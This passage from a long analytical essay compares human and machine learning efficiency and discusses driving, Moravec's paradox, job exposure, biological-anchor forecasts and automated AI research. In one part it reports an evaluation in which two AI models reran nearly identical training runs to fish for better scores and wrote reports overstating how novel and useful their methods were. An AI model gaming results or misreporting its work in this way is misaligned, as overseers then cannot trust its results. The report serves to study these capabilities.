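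Two years of driving around the clock is about 17,500 hours. That is almost 600 times as much practice as Byrnes allows, but less than a fifth of a sixteen-year-old's waking life. Even if Knoche is right, whether his program looks efficient depends on which comparison we use. Either way, it would not have done what Byrnes asked for, which was to learn driving quickly because of what it had learned elsewhere.

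Machines have learned parts of driving in very little time. NVIDIA's *Teaching a self-driving car to follow a lane in under 20 minutes* describes a real car that learned to keep to its lane on a private road by reinforcement learning. Its reward depended only on its speed and on how long it went before the safety driver took over. The researchers had tuned the method in a simulator first, and lane-keeping is a small part of driving. Boston University's *Cars that learn how to drive themselves by watching other cars* reports that a network trained on one hour of driving data reached its destination safely on 92% of trips in two virtual towns, a success rate too low for a teenager to get a licence. The network learned from the behaviour of all the cars in view, which gave it more examples per hour.

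*Learning to Drive is a Free Gift* (Herau, 2026) comes closer to Byrnes's experiment. It describes pretraining a driving model on millions of unlabelled dashcam clips, by analogy with people who develop an intuition for roads before they ever drive. But the clips are recordings of driving, so they are more like a childhood in the passenger seat than like Minecraft and books. Frontier models' quick learning in ARC-AGI-3 is evidence that broad pretraining can speed up learning an unfamiliar task, though, unlike in traffic, nothing in those games moves until the player does.

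Byrnes and Knoche agree that no current system could pass the test and that some ideas are missing. They disagree about whether those ideas amount to a new kind of learning or to additions to existing methods, and nobody has run the experiment that might show who is right.

### What forecasters expected, and where the cars run now

Forecasts about driverless cars have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. In April 2019 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. He reasoned that the cars Tesla was selling already had the necessary hardware and needed only better software. In early December 2026 Tesla's robotaxi fleet had just over 1,300 vehicles, according to a crowd-sourced count that Kothari cites.

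At about the time of Musk's forecast, the roboticist Rodney Brooks cited a much slower one from Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project and spoke of "30 to 50 years". Brooks trusted it because Urmson was an enthusiast with over ten years' experience of the work. Brooks reasoned that an AI with all human abilities could drive, so if self-driving cars were decades away, AGI must be at least as far off. Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix the next year. Urmson's range may still turn out right for cars that can drive themselves in all conditions, which engineers call Level 5, since IIHS notes that none exist yet. Waymo's cars are Level 4, meaning that they need no supervision but only work under certain conditions.

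LeCun's own expectations show that his comparison doesn't have to imply a late date for self-driving cars. In the interview *Most of today's AI approaches will never lead to true intelligence*, he called self-driving companies "a little too optimistic" for thinking that a large network could learn almost anything from enough data, but he also thought it entirely possible that Level 5 cars would arrive without common sense. The 20-hour comparison is about how a machine learns, and a company that can afford the data may not need its cars to learn as a teenager does. LeCun was right when he said in February 2026 that no car could teach itself to drive in 20 hours, but driverless cars were already carrying passengers in several American cities.

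Waymo's service reached 14 cities in September, when it began opening to riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By mid-October anyone could hail a car in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). Later that month the company was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). In California alone it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 51,000 a day. The service's economics are less settled than its driving, because almost half the miles its cars now drive there are without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

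Tesla is well behind. Its robotaxis had driven 1 million miles without a supervisor by early September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). On 2 December the company announced 10 million autonomous miles but did not say how many a human had supervised. Most of the fleet operates in Texas and Florida, which restrict such cars less than many other states. The Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, runs in Austin and Dallas and is due to start in Miami on 10 December.

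Tesla promised on its October earnings call that privately owned cars would drive unsupervised in 2027. On the same call, it skipped a top shareholder question about upgrades for cars with the older Hardware 3 computer (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). If Knoche is right that a small computer limits how well a car can drive, more driving data won't be enough to give the owners of those cars unsupervised driving.

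## Are the skills that take people longest to learn also the hardest for machines?

People also rank tasks by how long humans train for them, but across different kinds of work this is an unreliable guide to how hard the tasks are for machines, and in some comparisons the ranking is backwards. For example, a kitchen worker learns to wash dishes in days and a mathematician trains for about twenty years, so the ranking implies that machines will take over dishwashing before mathematics.

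### Moravec's paradox

The robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement was difficult or impossible. Rodney Brooks and Marvin Minsky made similar observations in the 1980s, and the pattern is now known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives the example that people struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but can easily draw a box around each cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but did not match people at finding the cats until the 2010s.

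Moravec's explanation was that a billion years of natural selection shaped the parts of the brain that handle sensing and movement, which work so well that we don't notice the effort. He called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and estimated that abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. On this view, abstract thought feels hard because people are still bad at it, and it may be fairly simple for a machine.

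Erdil thinks a skill's age alone can't explain the pattern. Basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He adds a second condition, that being better at the skill must have greatly helped animals survive and reproduce. Sight and movement meet both conditions.

Erdil also thinks the paradox surprises people because they judge how hard a skill is by how far the best performers exceed the typical one. Walking seems easy because nearly everyone does it well, while mathematics seems hard because a few mathematicians are many times more productive than their colleagues. He suggests that, among skills people have practised for equally long, machines should tend to master those with the widest spread in performance first. In December 2024 he expected the abstract parts of mathematics and research, along with software engineering, to be automated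 before car repair, plumbing and surgery. That order has held up so far, although he based it partly on how much training data each field has.

In January 2026, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody had tested the paradox. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, but AI researchers mostly discuss the ones that interest them. They say little about tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices.

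Leaving those tasks out could create the paradox by itself. Suppose there are 400 tasks: 100 easy for both people and machines, 100 hard for both, 100 easy only for people, and 100 easy only for machines. Machines find half of the tasks that are easy for people easy, and half of the tasks that are hard for people easy, so a task's difficulty for people doesn't predict its difficulty for machines. But if researchers ignore the first two groups, every remaining task that is easy for people is hard for machines.

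Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary story. The reasoning programs that impressed Moravec solved problems such as stacking blocks, where programmers could specify all the rules. Reasoning about law or science requires common sense, which is hard for machines according to the paradox. Computer vision was also a standard example of the paradox until deep learning greatly improved it around 2012. Most of the ideas behind that breakthrough predated Moravec's book, but researchers had not yet run them on graphics chips.

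He suggests that it matters more whether a task is closed, like chess, or open-ended, like legal argument. A program can play millions of games of chess and learn at once who won each, but nobody can mark millions of legal arguments quickly and accurately. This is a strong objection to the paradox as a general law, but it is compatible with the narrower claim that some things a toddler does remain hard to build into machines.

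### Years of training and exposure to AI

Occupations provide a sample of tasks that AI researchers did not choose for their interest. Eloundou and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, used a US database of 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. They counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, would let a person do it in half the time or less without loss of quality. Tasks that needed additional software counted half:

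exposure = share exposed to the model alone + 0.5 × share exposed only with additional software

If an occupation has ten tasks, two exposed to the model alone and four only with additional software, its exposure is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, or 40%. Both human raters and GPT-4 judged the tasks, but the averages below come from the human ratings.

| Preparation the job requires | Examples | Average exposure | Workers in occupations more than 50% exposed |
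|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 months | Dishwashers, floor sanders | 6% | 0% |
| 3 to 12 months | Bank tellers, orderlies | 16% | 6.1% |
| 1 to 2 years | Electricians, medical assistants | 26% | 10.6% |
| 2 to 4 years | Graphic designers, database administrators | 47% | 34.5% |
| More than 4 years | Lawyers, pharmacists | 43% | 26.5% |

Exposure rises with preparation, then dips slightly in the group that needs the most preparation. A lawyer's work has about seven times the exposure of a dishwasher's, but exposure doesn't measure how easy a job is for a machine.

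The kind of training matters as well as its length. Occupations that people enter through an apprenticeship, which usually lasts several years, had an average exposure of only 4%. The average was 18% for occupations with long on-the-job training and 42% for those with none, presumably because many of the latter require a degree instead. A likely reason for the gap is that schools and universities teach largely through text, which language models also learn from. Apprentices learn by watching and handling things, and much of what they learn has never been written down.

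However, a task can count as exposed even if models can't do it competently by themselves. For example, a lawyer might need two hours to write a contract but only one to correct a model's draft, even if the model's drafts have always needed correcting. The raters were also estimating what models could do, often in occupations they didn't know well. GPT-4 rated all of a mathematician's tasks as exposed in 2023, when language models were far from being able to prove major theorems.

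In a survey launched in April 2026, Anthropic (2026) asked users of its model Claude what share of their tasks AI could do entirely on its own, and linked about 9,700 answers to records of how those people used Claude. Across occupations, the share they reported was lower than exposure ratings. People with at least 15 years of experience put it about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work did. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned judgement and knowledge of the situation. More experienced respondents were especially likely to mention building trust and managing people.

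This is some evidence that, within an occupation, the skills that take people longest to learn are harder for AI. But senior people also do different tasks from beginners, and they may overrate what their experience adds. The respondents were regular Claude users, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, so the result may not hold for electricians or nurses.

### Schooling and success

In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) sampled a million conversations with Claude from one week in November 2025 and had Claude estimate how many years of schooling someone would need to understand each request. Claude succeeded on 70% of tasks that needed less than a high-school education and 66% of those at college level.

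The time saved rose with schooling. Requests at the level of 12 years of school got done about 9 times as fast as a person working alone could do them, and requests at 16 years about 12 times as fast. Multiplying by the success rates gives a rough allowance for failures:

12 years: 9 × 0.70 = 6.3

16 years: 12 × 0.66 = 7.9

Even after this allowance, the college-level tasks gained more. (The 70% is for tasks below high-school level, so it may slightly flatter the first figure.)

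A drop of four percentage points is small for a difference of several years of schooling. Success varied more with the kind of request. Claude succeeded on 78% of requests for help with everyday life and 61% of those for software development. The software requests also needed more schooling, about 14 years compared with 9, but the overall figures suggest that schooling would account for only a small part of the 17-point gap.

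These numbers are an imperfect test of difficulty. People choose what to bring to Claude and may avoid tasks they expect it to fail, which would raise the success rates. Claude also judged its own success, though Appel and colleagues checked its judgements against a human researcher's on a small set of conversations. Finally, the schooling needed to read a request differs from the training needed to carry it out. For example, a question about a leaking pipe can be very simple to read but take a plumber's training to answer.

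### Mathematicians, doctors and robots

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Narayanan's claim in January that superhuman AI reasoning was a myth is no longer tenable for mathematics. The result does fit his distinction between closed and open-ended tasks, because a computer can reliably check whether a proof is valid.

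Microsoft AI compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated medical cases in which both had to decide what to ask and which tests to order. The study appeared in *Science* in October 2026, and the company describes it in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The cases that were harder for the doctors were therefore no harder for the system. However, a simulated case has a known answer and someone has already written down the findings, whereas a doctor on a ward has to examine the patient and decide what is worth noting.

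A nurse usually trains for fewer years than a physician, yet robots can do little of a nurse's physical work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) puts nursing and general repair among the jobs least exposed to robots, even in highly controlled surroundings. Warehouse work and driving are among the most exposed. The workers most exposed to robots tend to have less education, the reverse of the pattern for language models.

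The same analysis also counts against the idea that physical work is always hard for machines. Physical tasks take up 46% of working time in the United States, and robots can do 74% of them in at least some setting:

0.46 × 0.74 = 0.34, or 34% of all working time

Most of the tasks robots can do are possible for them only in limited settings. 최 (2026) explains in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* that the researchers distinguished between places designed for robots, such as assembly lines, reasonably orderly places, such as warehouses, and unpredictable ones, such as roads. A home is closer to the unpredictable end, since no two kitchens are alike and people leave things on the floor. When Narayanan wrote his essay, he was still asking whether household robots would ever fold clothes and load dishwashers.

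Robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of job tasks. They can compete in some jobs, such as packing, where they can do 97% of the tasks. Even within one job, such as welding, the length of training can be a misleading guide to what is hard to automate. A robot with cameras can do the welding, which takes a person long practice. But a welder also moves large parts, inspects the work and climbs ladders, and some of these tasks, like climbing a ladder, take a person almost no training. Automating them as well would cost about five times as much as paying a person.

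### How long the task itself takes

Training time is how long someone needs to learn a task, and task time is how long a trained person takes to do it once. A radiologist may read an X-ray in a few minutes after more than ten years of training, while a night guard may need only a few weeks of training for an eight-hour shift.

Researchers increasingly measure what AI can do by how long tasks take people. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives skilled people and models the same tasks and estimates a time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Appel and colleagues found that success also falls as tasks get longer in ordinary use. When businesses sent Claude single requests through its programming interface, it succeeded on about 60% of tasks that would take a person under an hour and about 45% of those that would take five hours or more. The fitted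 line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. In chat, where users could correct Claude along the way, extending the line put the crossing at about 19 hours, so the odds of success on tasks of the same length can differ greatly depending on how much help the model gets.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents completed research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures for two task lengths.

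| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Longer tasks were harder in both months, but less so than one might expect. Agents completed 35% of tasks of four to eight hours. They would have completed only 21% (0.46 × 0.46) if each were two shorter tasks in a row, with an independent 46% chance of success on each. Agents may be catching some of their own mistakes, or the longer tasks may include more work that suits them.

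The kind of work mattered far more than the length of the task. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code that serves finished models to users. This 54-point difference is about five times the October difference between the two task lengths. Monitoring may take a person hours mainly because the run itself does, whereas writing serving code may take hours because many parts have to work together quickly and without error.

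Within one kind of work, human task time is a useful but rough guide to how hard a task will be for a model, though OpenAI's agents moved well past their March success rates within seven months. Years of training are a weaker guide even there, because schooling had little effect on Claude's success. Neither measure predicts whether a proof will be harder for a machine than a contract or a nurse's shift, because that depends on how much relevant data the machine can learn from, whether it can check its results, and how predictable its surroundings are.

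## What can learning efficiency tell us about when AI will become competent?

The gap between human and machine learning isn't enough to predict when human-level AI will arrive. Bouchard, Byrnes and Knoche all start from this gap but disagree about how soon such AI could arrive and how much computation it would need, because they make different assumptions about what machines lack and how hard that will be to add.

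### Three forecasts from one gap

In late 2025 Bouchard put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well below 1 in 1,000. Bouchard argues that a general intelligence has to learn new things quickly from little data, that current systems can't, that no feasible amount of extra data or computation will make up for this, and that nobody knows how to fix it. According to *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, language models have made no progress on data efficiency or on any of the other five problems it lists, which include continual learning and reliability. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on the website of Wellesley College's computer science department, also concludes that AGI needs breakthroughs that won't come from spending more on larger language models.

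The weakest step is from "nobody knows how" to "not for a long time". Suppose AGI by 2032 requires solutions to all six of Bouchard's problems, and that the problems are independent. A 32% chance of solving each one is then enough to give roughly Bouchard's figure:

0.32⁶ ≈ 0.001

Moderate doubts about each problem can therefore produce very long odds. But the problems are probably connected. For example, Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) treats poor sample efficiency and poor generalisation as likely to be connected. If one discovery solved all six problems, the chance would be 32% rather than 0.1%. A discovery can also spread quickly. As one reader of Knoche's post pointed out, reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers became a central part of training for every frontier model during 2025.

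Bouchard also argued that models barely generalise, because no language model had ever produced a correct new idea in any field. Alpöge has since found a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, so that claim no longer holds. The proof shows that a model can learn inefficiently and still discover something new, though it doesn't show that models learn from few examples.

Byrnes agrees with Bouchard that current methods lack something fundamental, and told Knoche that he saw no conflict between what they inferred from the gap. He also estimates that, once someone finds the missing method, a single gaming graphics card will be enough to train a human-level system.

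The brain shows that an efficient learner is possible, but not how soon people will learn to build one. The hardware estimate also has problems. A card that matches a brain's speed would need 20 years to do as much computing as a brain does by age 20. Twenty cards could do it in a year if the work divided evenly, and they would still be cheap. Memory is a bigger obstacle. A top consumer card has about 32 gigabytes, enough for at most 64 billion weights at half a byte each, and by Patel's count the brain has about 1,600 times as many synapses. Byrnes doesn't accept that a brain is like a huge language model, and points out that the cortex's circuits look nothing like a transformer's layers. He may be right, but his forecast would then depend mainly on a theory of what the brain computes, as he acknowledges.

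Knoche thinks that most of the gap in learning efficiency between humans and machines comes from unfair comparisons, and that known methods such as world models, replaying old experience, synthetic data and larger networks can close most of the rest. These methods generally use more computation to learn more from each example, so he expects training an AGI to take at least a thousand times as much computing as the best consumer graphics card could supply. He therefore rejects both Byrnes's view that AGI will need little computing and Bouchard's view that it is far off.

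Knoche's weakest premise is that these methods will work together outside the settings where researchers have tested them. He acknowledges that nobody has built a world model broad enough for a language model to train inside. His claim about computation also generalises from existing methods, and one of his own examples is an exception, since training first on cellular automata saved both text and computation. He also argues that a better learning rule is unlikely to be what is missing, because the rules that neuroscientists have proposed for the brain do no better on graphics chips than the standard one. That is evidence against those rules, but the brain may use one that nobody has proposed.

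### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the comparison with the brain to make a formal forecast of when a company could afford to train "transformative AI". By this she meant a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In a draft report, she estimated how much computation the brain's development took, under several interpretations called biological anchors, and projected when that much computation would become affordable.

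The simplest anchor is one human lifetime. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and takes about 32 years, or 10⁹ seconds, to mature, the total is:

10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

At the other extreme, Cotra estimated all the computation that nervous systems have done since the first neurons evolved. She assumed that about 10²¹ ancestral animals were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm. The total is about 10⁴¹ operations, or roughly 5,000 per second for each animal over 600 million years.

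The research group Epoch AI summarised the method in 2022 and listed the weight Cotra gave each anchor. She adjusted most of her medians to account for evidence from machine learning.

| Anchor | Median computation (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, quick feedback | 10³² | 15% |
| Network with as many weights as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
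| Brain-sized network, medium feedback | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, slow feedback | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

The lifetime median is 10,000 times the simple product, partly because Cotra expected engineers to do worse than nature, as they often have with other technologies. She also gave this anchor little weight. Taken at face value, it implied a substantial chance that a training run the size of AlphaStar's would produce transformative AI, which AlphaStar's run did not.

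For the brain-sized networks, the calculation is roughly:

training computation = operations per second of experience × seconds of experience per example × number of examples

A second of experience here means the amount of data a person takes in during one second, such as three or four words of text. The middle term, which Cotra calls the effective horizon length, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. That may be about a second for predicting the next word, but it could be years for running a company. Cotra considered values from one second to a billion seconds and called this her largest source of uncertainty. The number of examples comes from scaling laws for artificial networks.

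Cotra's lifetime anchor assumes that a machine can learn about as efficiently as a person, while her anchors based on brain-sized networks assume that it needs as many examples as artificial networks of that size would. She gave the lifetime anchor 5% of the weight and the network anchors 65%, in effect betting that machines would remain much less efficient than people. Her model gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030 and 47% before 2050, and she chose 2050 as her median.

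### Passing the lifetime figure

Google's PaLM, a language model from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, more than twice the simple lifetime product. PaLM could write fluently and solve some school-level word problems, but it couldn't do most people's jobs. The computation in leading training runs has been growing by a factor of about 3.6 a year. Four more years at that rate give:

2.5 × 10²⁴ × 3.6⁴ ≈ 4 × 10²⁶ operations

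A leading run in 2026 would therefore use about 400 times the lifetime product, but 1/25 of Cotra's adjusted median of 10²⁸. During those four years, models went from school problems to famous open conjectures, but OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they received in October.

Thus, with the methods of 2022, training with as much computation as a brain is estimated to do in a lifetime was not enough for human-level AI. Byrnes can read this as evidence that the brain uses a better algorithm. By his estimate of the brain's speed, a lifetime takes only 10²² to 10²³ operations, which GPT-3's training had already matched in 2020. But the brain may also do far more useful computation than either estimate allows, and a person starts with whatever evolution supplied, so the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

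### What the anchors got wrong

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) credits Cotra with foreseeing that AI would improve mainly through more computation and that spending on data centres would soar. It attributes her predicted date being too late mostly to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, based largely on a study of image recognition, and warned that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other part of the model. The actual improvement was about 200% a year, so the computation needed for a given result fell by two-thirds annually.

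Together with faster growth in computing itself, this made effective computation grow 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Over six years the error compounds:

(10.7 ÷ 3.6)⁶ ≈ 690

Gaining twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at a constant growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. In 2023, Tom Davidson updated the model to allow for AI speeding up its own development, which gave a median date of 2043. When John Crox put the observed growth rates into Davidson's version in 2025, that date moved to 2030.

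Correcting one input doesn't show that the anchors themselves are sound. Even by the blog's account, their success may have been luck, since the high and low ones roughly cancel out. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defends a more modest use of the method, to set limits on when transformative AI might arrive. Those limits are wide, because the lifetime product and the evolution total are 17 orders of magnitude apart, a gap that would take more than 16 years of growth to cover even at the faster rate.

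The 200% figure also doesn't show that machines came to learn from fewer examples. Forethought thinks much of the measured gain plausibly came from better data. Patel, who doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient, points out that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can copy data by querying a public model, but not its training techniques, so he infers that data drives progress. If so, Cotra was right to expect inefficient learning, but her forecast was still too slow. AI companies made up for much of the inefficiency with better data and more computation.

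### Why inefficient training can pay

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel explains why companies can afford this. A person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer would never be worth training, because life is too short and one person can work on only one project at a time. A company trains a model once and then runs it in as many sessions as customers want. Economists call spreading a fixed cost in this way amortisation:

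cost per use = training cost ÷ number of uses + cost of running the model once

If a skill costs $10 million to train and is used 10 million times, training adds $1 to the running cost of each use. The table shows how much a hundredfold improvement in learning efficiency would save, assuming the training cost falls in proportion.

| Number of uses | Training cost per use at $10 million | Training cost per use at $100,000 |
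|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $1 | $0.01 |
| 100,000 | $100 | $1 |
| 1,000 | $10,000 | $100 |

For a common task, such as fixing a routine software bug, the improvement saves 99 cents, which may not matter to a customer who would otherwise pay a programmer $50. For a task that comes up a thousand times in all, the improvement determines whether automation makes sense. Knoche similarly expects that, even if machines stay a hundred times less data-efficient than people, people will keep an advantage only in work that costs more to automate than it pays in wages and that changes faster than companies can retrain their models.

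The argument applies to skills that a company knows about in advance and can get data for. Patel thinks much white-collar work is common enough to qualify, but that software engineers, among others, face problems every day that are very different from anything in the training data. Research on AI can't determine how much of a job consists of such problems, because that depends on the job.

### Where efficiency still limits machines

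There are hardly any examples of some kinds of work. Bouchard notes that almost no recordings of psychotherapy sessions exist because of privacy, and that even professors of clinical psychology have trouble showing their students real therapy. Business negotiations mostly happen behind closed doors, and many obscure factory tools have never been filmed in use.

Even a well-documented job may lack useful training data. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) points out that most text about work describes it or gives advice rather than recording how it is done, step by step. Computer code is an exception, because the text is the work. Reed compares training AI for most other jobs to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. His example is the card game Dominion, where a model can write persuasive strategy advice and still play poorly.

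When trials are slow or expensive, machines can't easily collect large numbers of examples. Patel says that a person can learn to operate a robot arm or a humanoid robot by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't taught AI to do complex, open-ended work with them. Since the robots' bodies are evidently good enough when a person controls them, Patel blames slow learning for the absence of an enormous robotics industry. This explanation leaves out the cost and reliability of the hardware, but the remote-control comparison does rule out many mechanical explanations.

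New situations cause trouble because past examples no longer fit. Bouchard relays a conjecture by some top StarCraft players that AlphaStar stopped climbing because each region has only about 200 grandmasters, who met the program repeatedly and learned to beat it while its weights stayed fixed. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by October the best models won over 90% of their runs at the lowest difficulty of the strategy video game Slay the Spire, which models had struggled to beat six months before. But the improvement came between generations of models, so it doesn't show that any one model learned by playing.

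### Can AI skip the practice?

Reed thinks that better learning algorithms won't remove these limits, because nobody gets good at most things without practice. If no data on a task exist, a learner that needs a thousand times less data still has nothing to learn from. He argues that simulation can't fill the gap, because an AI can't check its progress at a skill without access to the real thing. On one programming test, for example, the people who maintain the software would have rejected nearly half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. When work depends on what customers, voters or opponents want, some of the information needed doesn't exist until those people react. Reed therefore expects that an AI company that automated its own research would get better at its tests without becoming superhuman at much else.

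Forethought, a research organisation, accepts that the need for data will slow AI down but doesn't accept that it will stop progress from accelerating. It argues that automated researchers could design a learning algorithm that needs as few examples as a person does. The algorithm behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, can master either chess or Go, even though a network trained on chess is useless at Go. Similarly, human learning evolved among hunter-gatherers but also works for string theory. A good enough algorithm developed in a data centre could therefore learn each job outside it from a few months of ordinary, messy records.

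AlphaZero is weak support for this, since chess and Go both have fixed rules and a perfect simulator. Human learning is better evidence, but evolution tested it in the real world over a very long time. Reed asks how researchers in a data centre could tell which of two learning algorithms was better without a wide range of real problems to test them on. Forethought replies that the researchers could test them in at least one real workplace, the AI company itself.

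Efficient learning would reduce the number of trials a machine needs, but it can't shorten each trial. If a business strategy takes two years to succeed or fail, and a learner needs ten attempts, each building on the last, learning will take 20 years. A thousand copies could try a thousand strategies at once, but none could use the others' results until two years had passed. Reed's claim that practice can't be skipped is strongest for such work. For a task with results in minutes, such as answering a customer's question, a sample-efficient AI could get its practice on the job in days, as a new employee does.

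### Could AI close the gap itself?

Patel says AI companies plan to handle jobs full of unfamiliar problems by first automating AI research, then having the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an early test of whether models can do such research. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to train a model after pretraining. Each had 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a method recently published by human researchers, which neither model had seen.

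That method, from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), is itself a way to learn more from each attempt. A model tries a problem and gets detailed feedback, such as an error message from a program. The same model then reviews its attempt with the feedback, which changes how likely it finds each possible next token. Training moves the model's original probabilities towards these better-informed ones, in effect turning what the model picked up in context into lasting changes to its weights. A failed attempt can yield a correction at every token instead of a single mark of "wrong", so learning can begin before the model has solved anything.

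GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% if we ignore how much its changes slowed training. This gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both also wrote reports that made their methods sound newer and more useful than they were. Newer models that already knew of the human method still fell short of its published result. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by partly rebuilding it.

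The comparison is harsh in one respect, because Epoch chose a human idea that had already worked. Many research teams given the same chips and task would also have found nothing as good. The comparison also covers only one task, but other tests point the same way. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents look for ways to train a small language model in fewer steps. The baseline was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did much better than other models, but no agent produced a fundamentally new method. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* attributes agents' failures partly to a lack of creativity and judgement.

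The human record in Prime Intellect's test is a reduction of 21%. If each step uses the same amount of text, closing a 100,000-fold gap would take about 49 reductions of that size. Small improvements might still add up quickly if AI made research much faster. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is advancing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

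These findings are compatible with Epoch's. AI can speed up research by writing code and running experiments while people supply the new ideas. METR's estimate is about how fast models' overall capabilities improve. More data and computation can improve those capabilities without any gain in learning efficiency.

### How the forecasts have fared

Most forecasts that leaned on learning efficiency have deadlines that haven't arrived.

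| Forecast | Made | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra: even odds of transformative AI by about 2050 | 2020 | Cotra moved her date to 2040 in 2022; effective computation has grown far faster than she assumed |
| Bouchard: less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of AGI before the end of 2032 | Late 2025 | Open, but models have since produced the kind of new ideas whose absence Bouchard cited |
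| Reed: automating AI research won't quickly produce superhuman ability in most other fields | May 2026 | Untested, because no company has fully automated its research |
| Patel: more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than in 2026 | June 2026 | Open |

Patel's forecast will be hard to interpret even in 2028. He expects demand for engineers to rise largely because AI makes them more productive, so demand could rise while AI takes over most of what engineers do now.

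Forecasts based on trends in what models can do have had a clearer test, and most underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best model would have a time horizon of about 24 hours on software tasks by the end of the year, with an 80% chance of it being under 40. By March METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the model before it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative, though METR's estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 5 to 66 hours.

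Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. The general public and the people with the best records of predicting world events underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have predicted progress well.

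Lifland and colleagues have since brought their forecasts forward. In August, the most optimistic of them gave even odds that before 2029 a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. In November, all of them thought this would probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

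## What do children bring to the learning of social norms?

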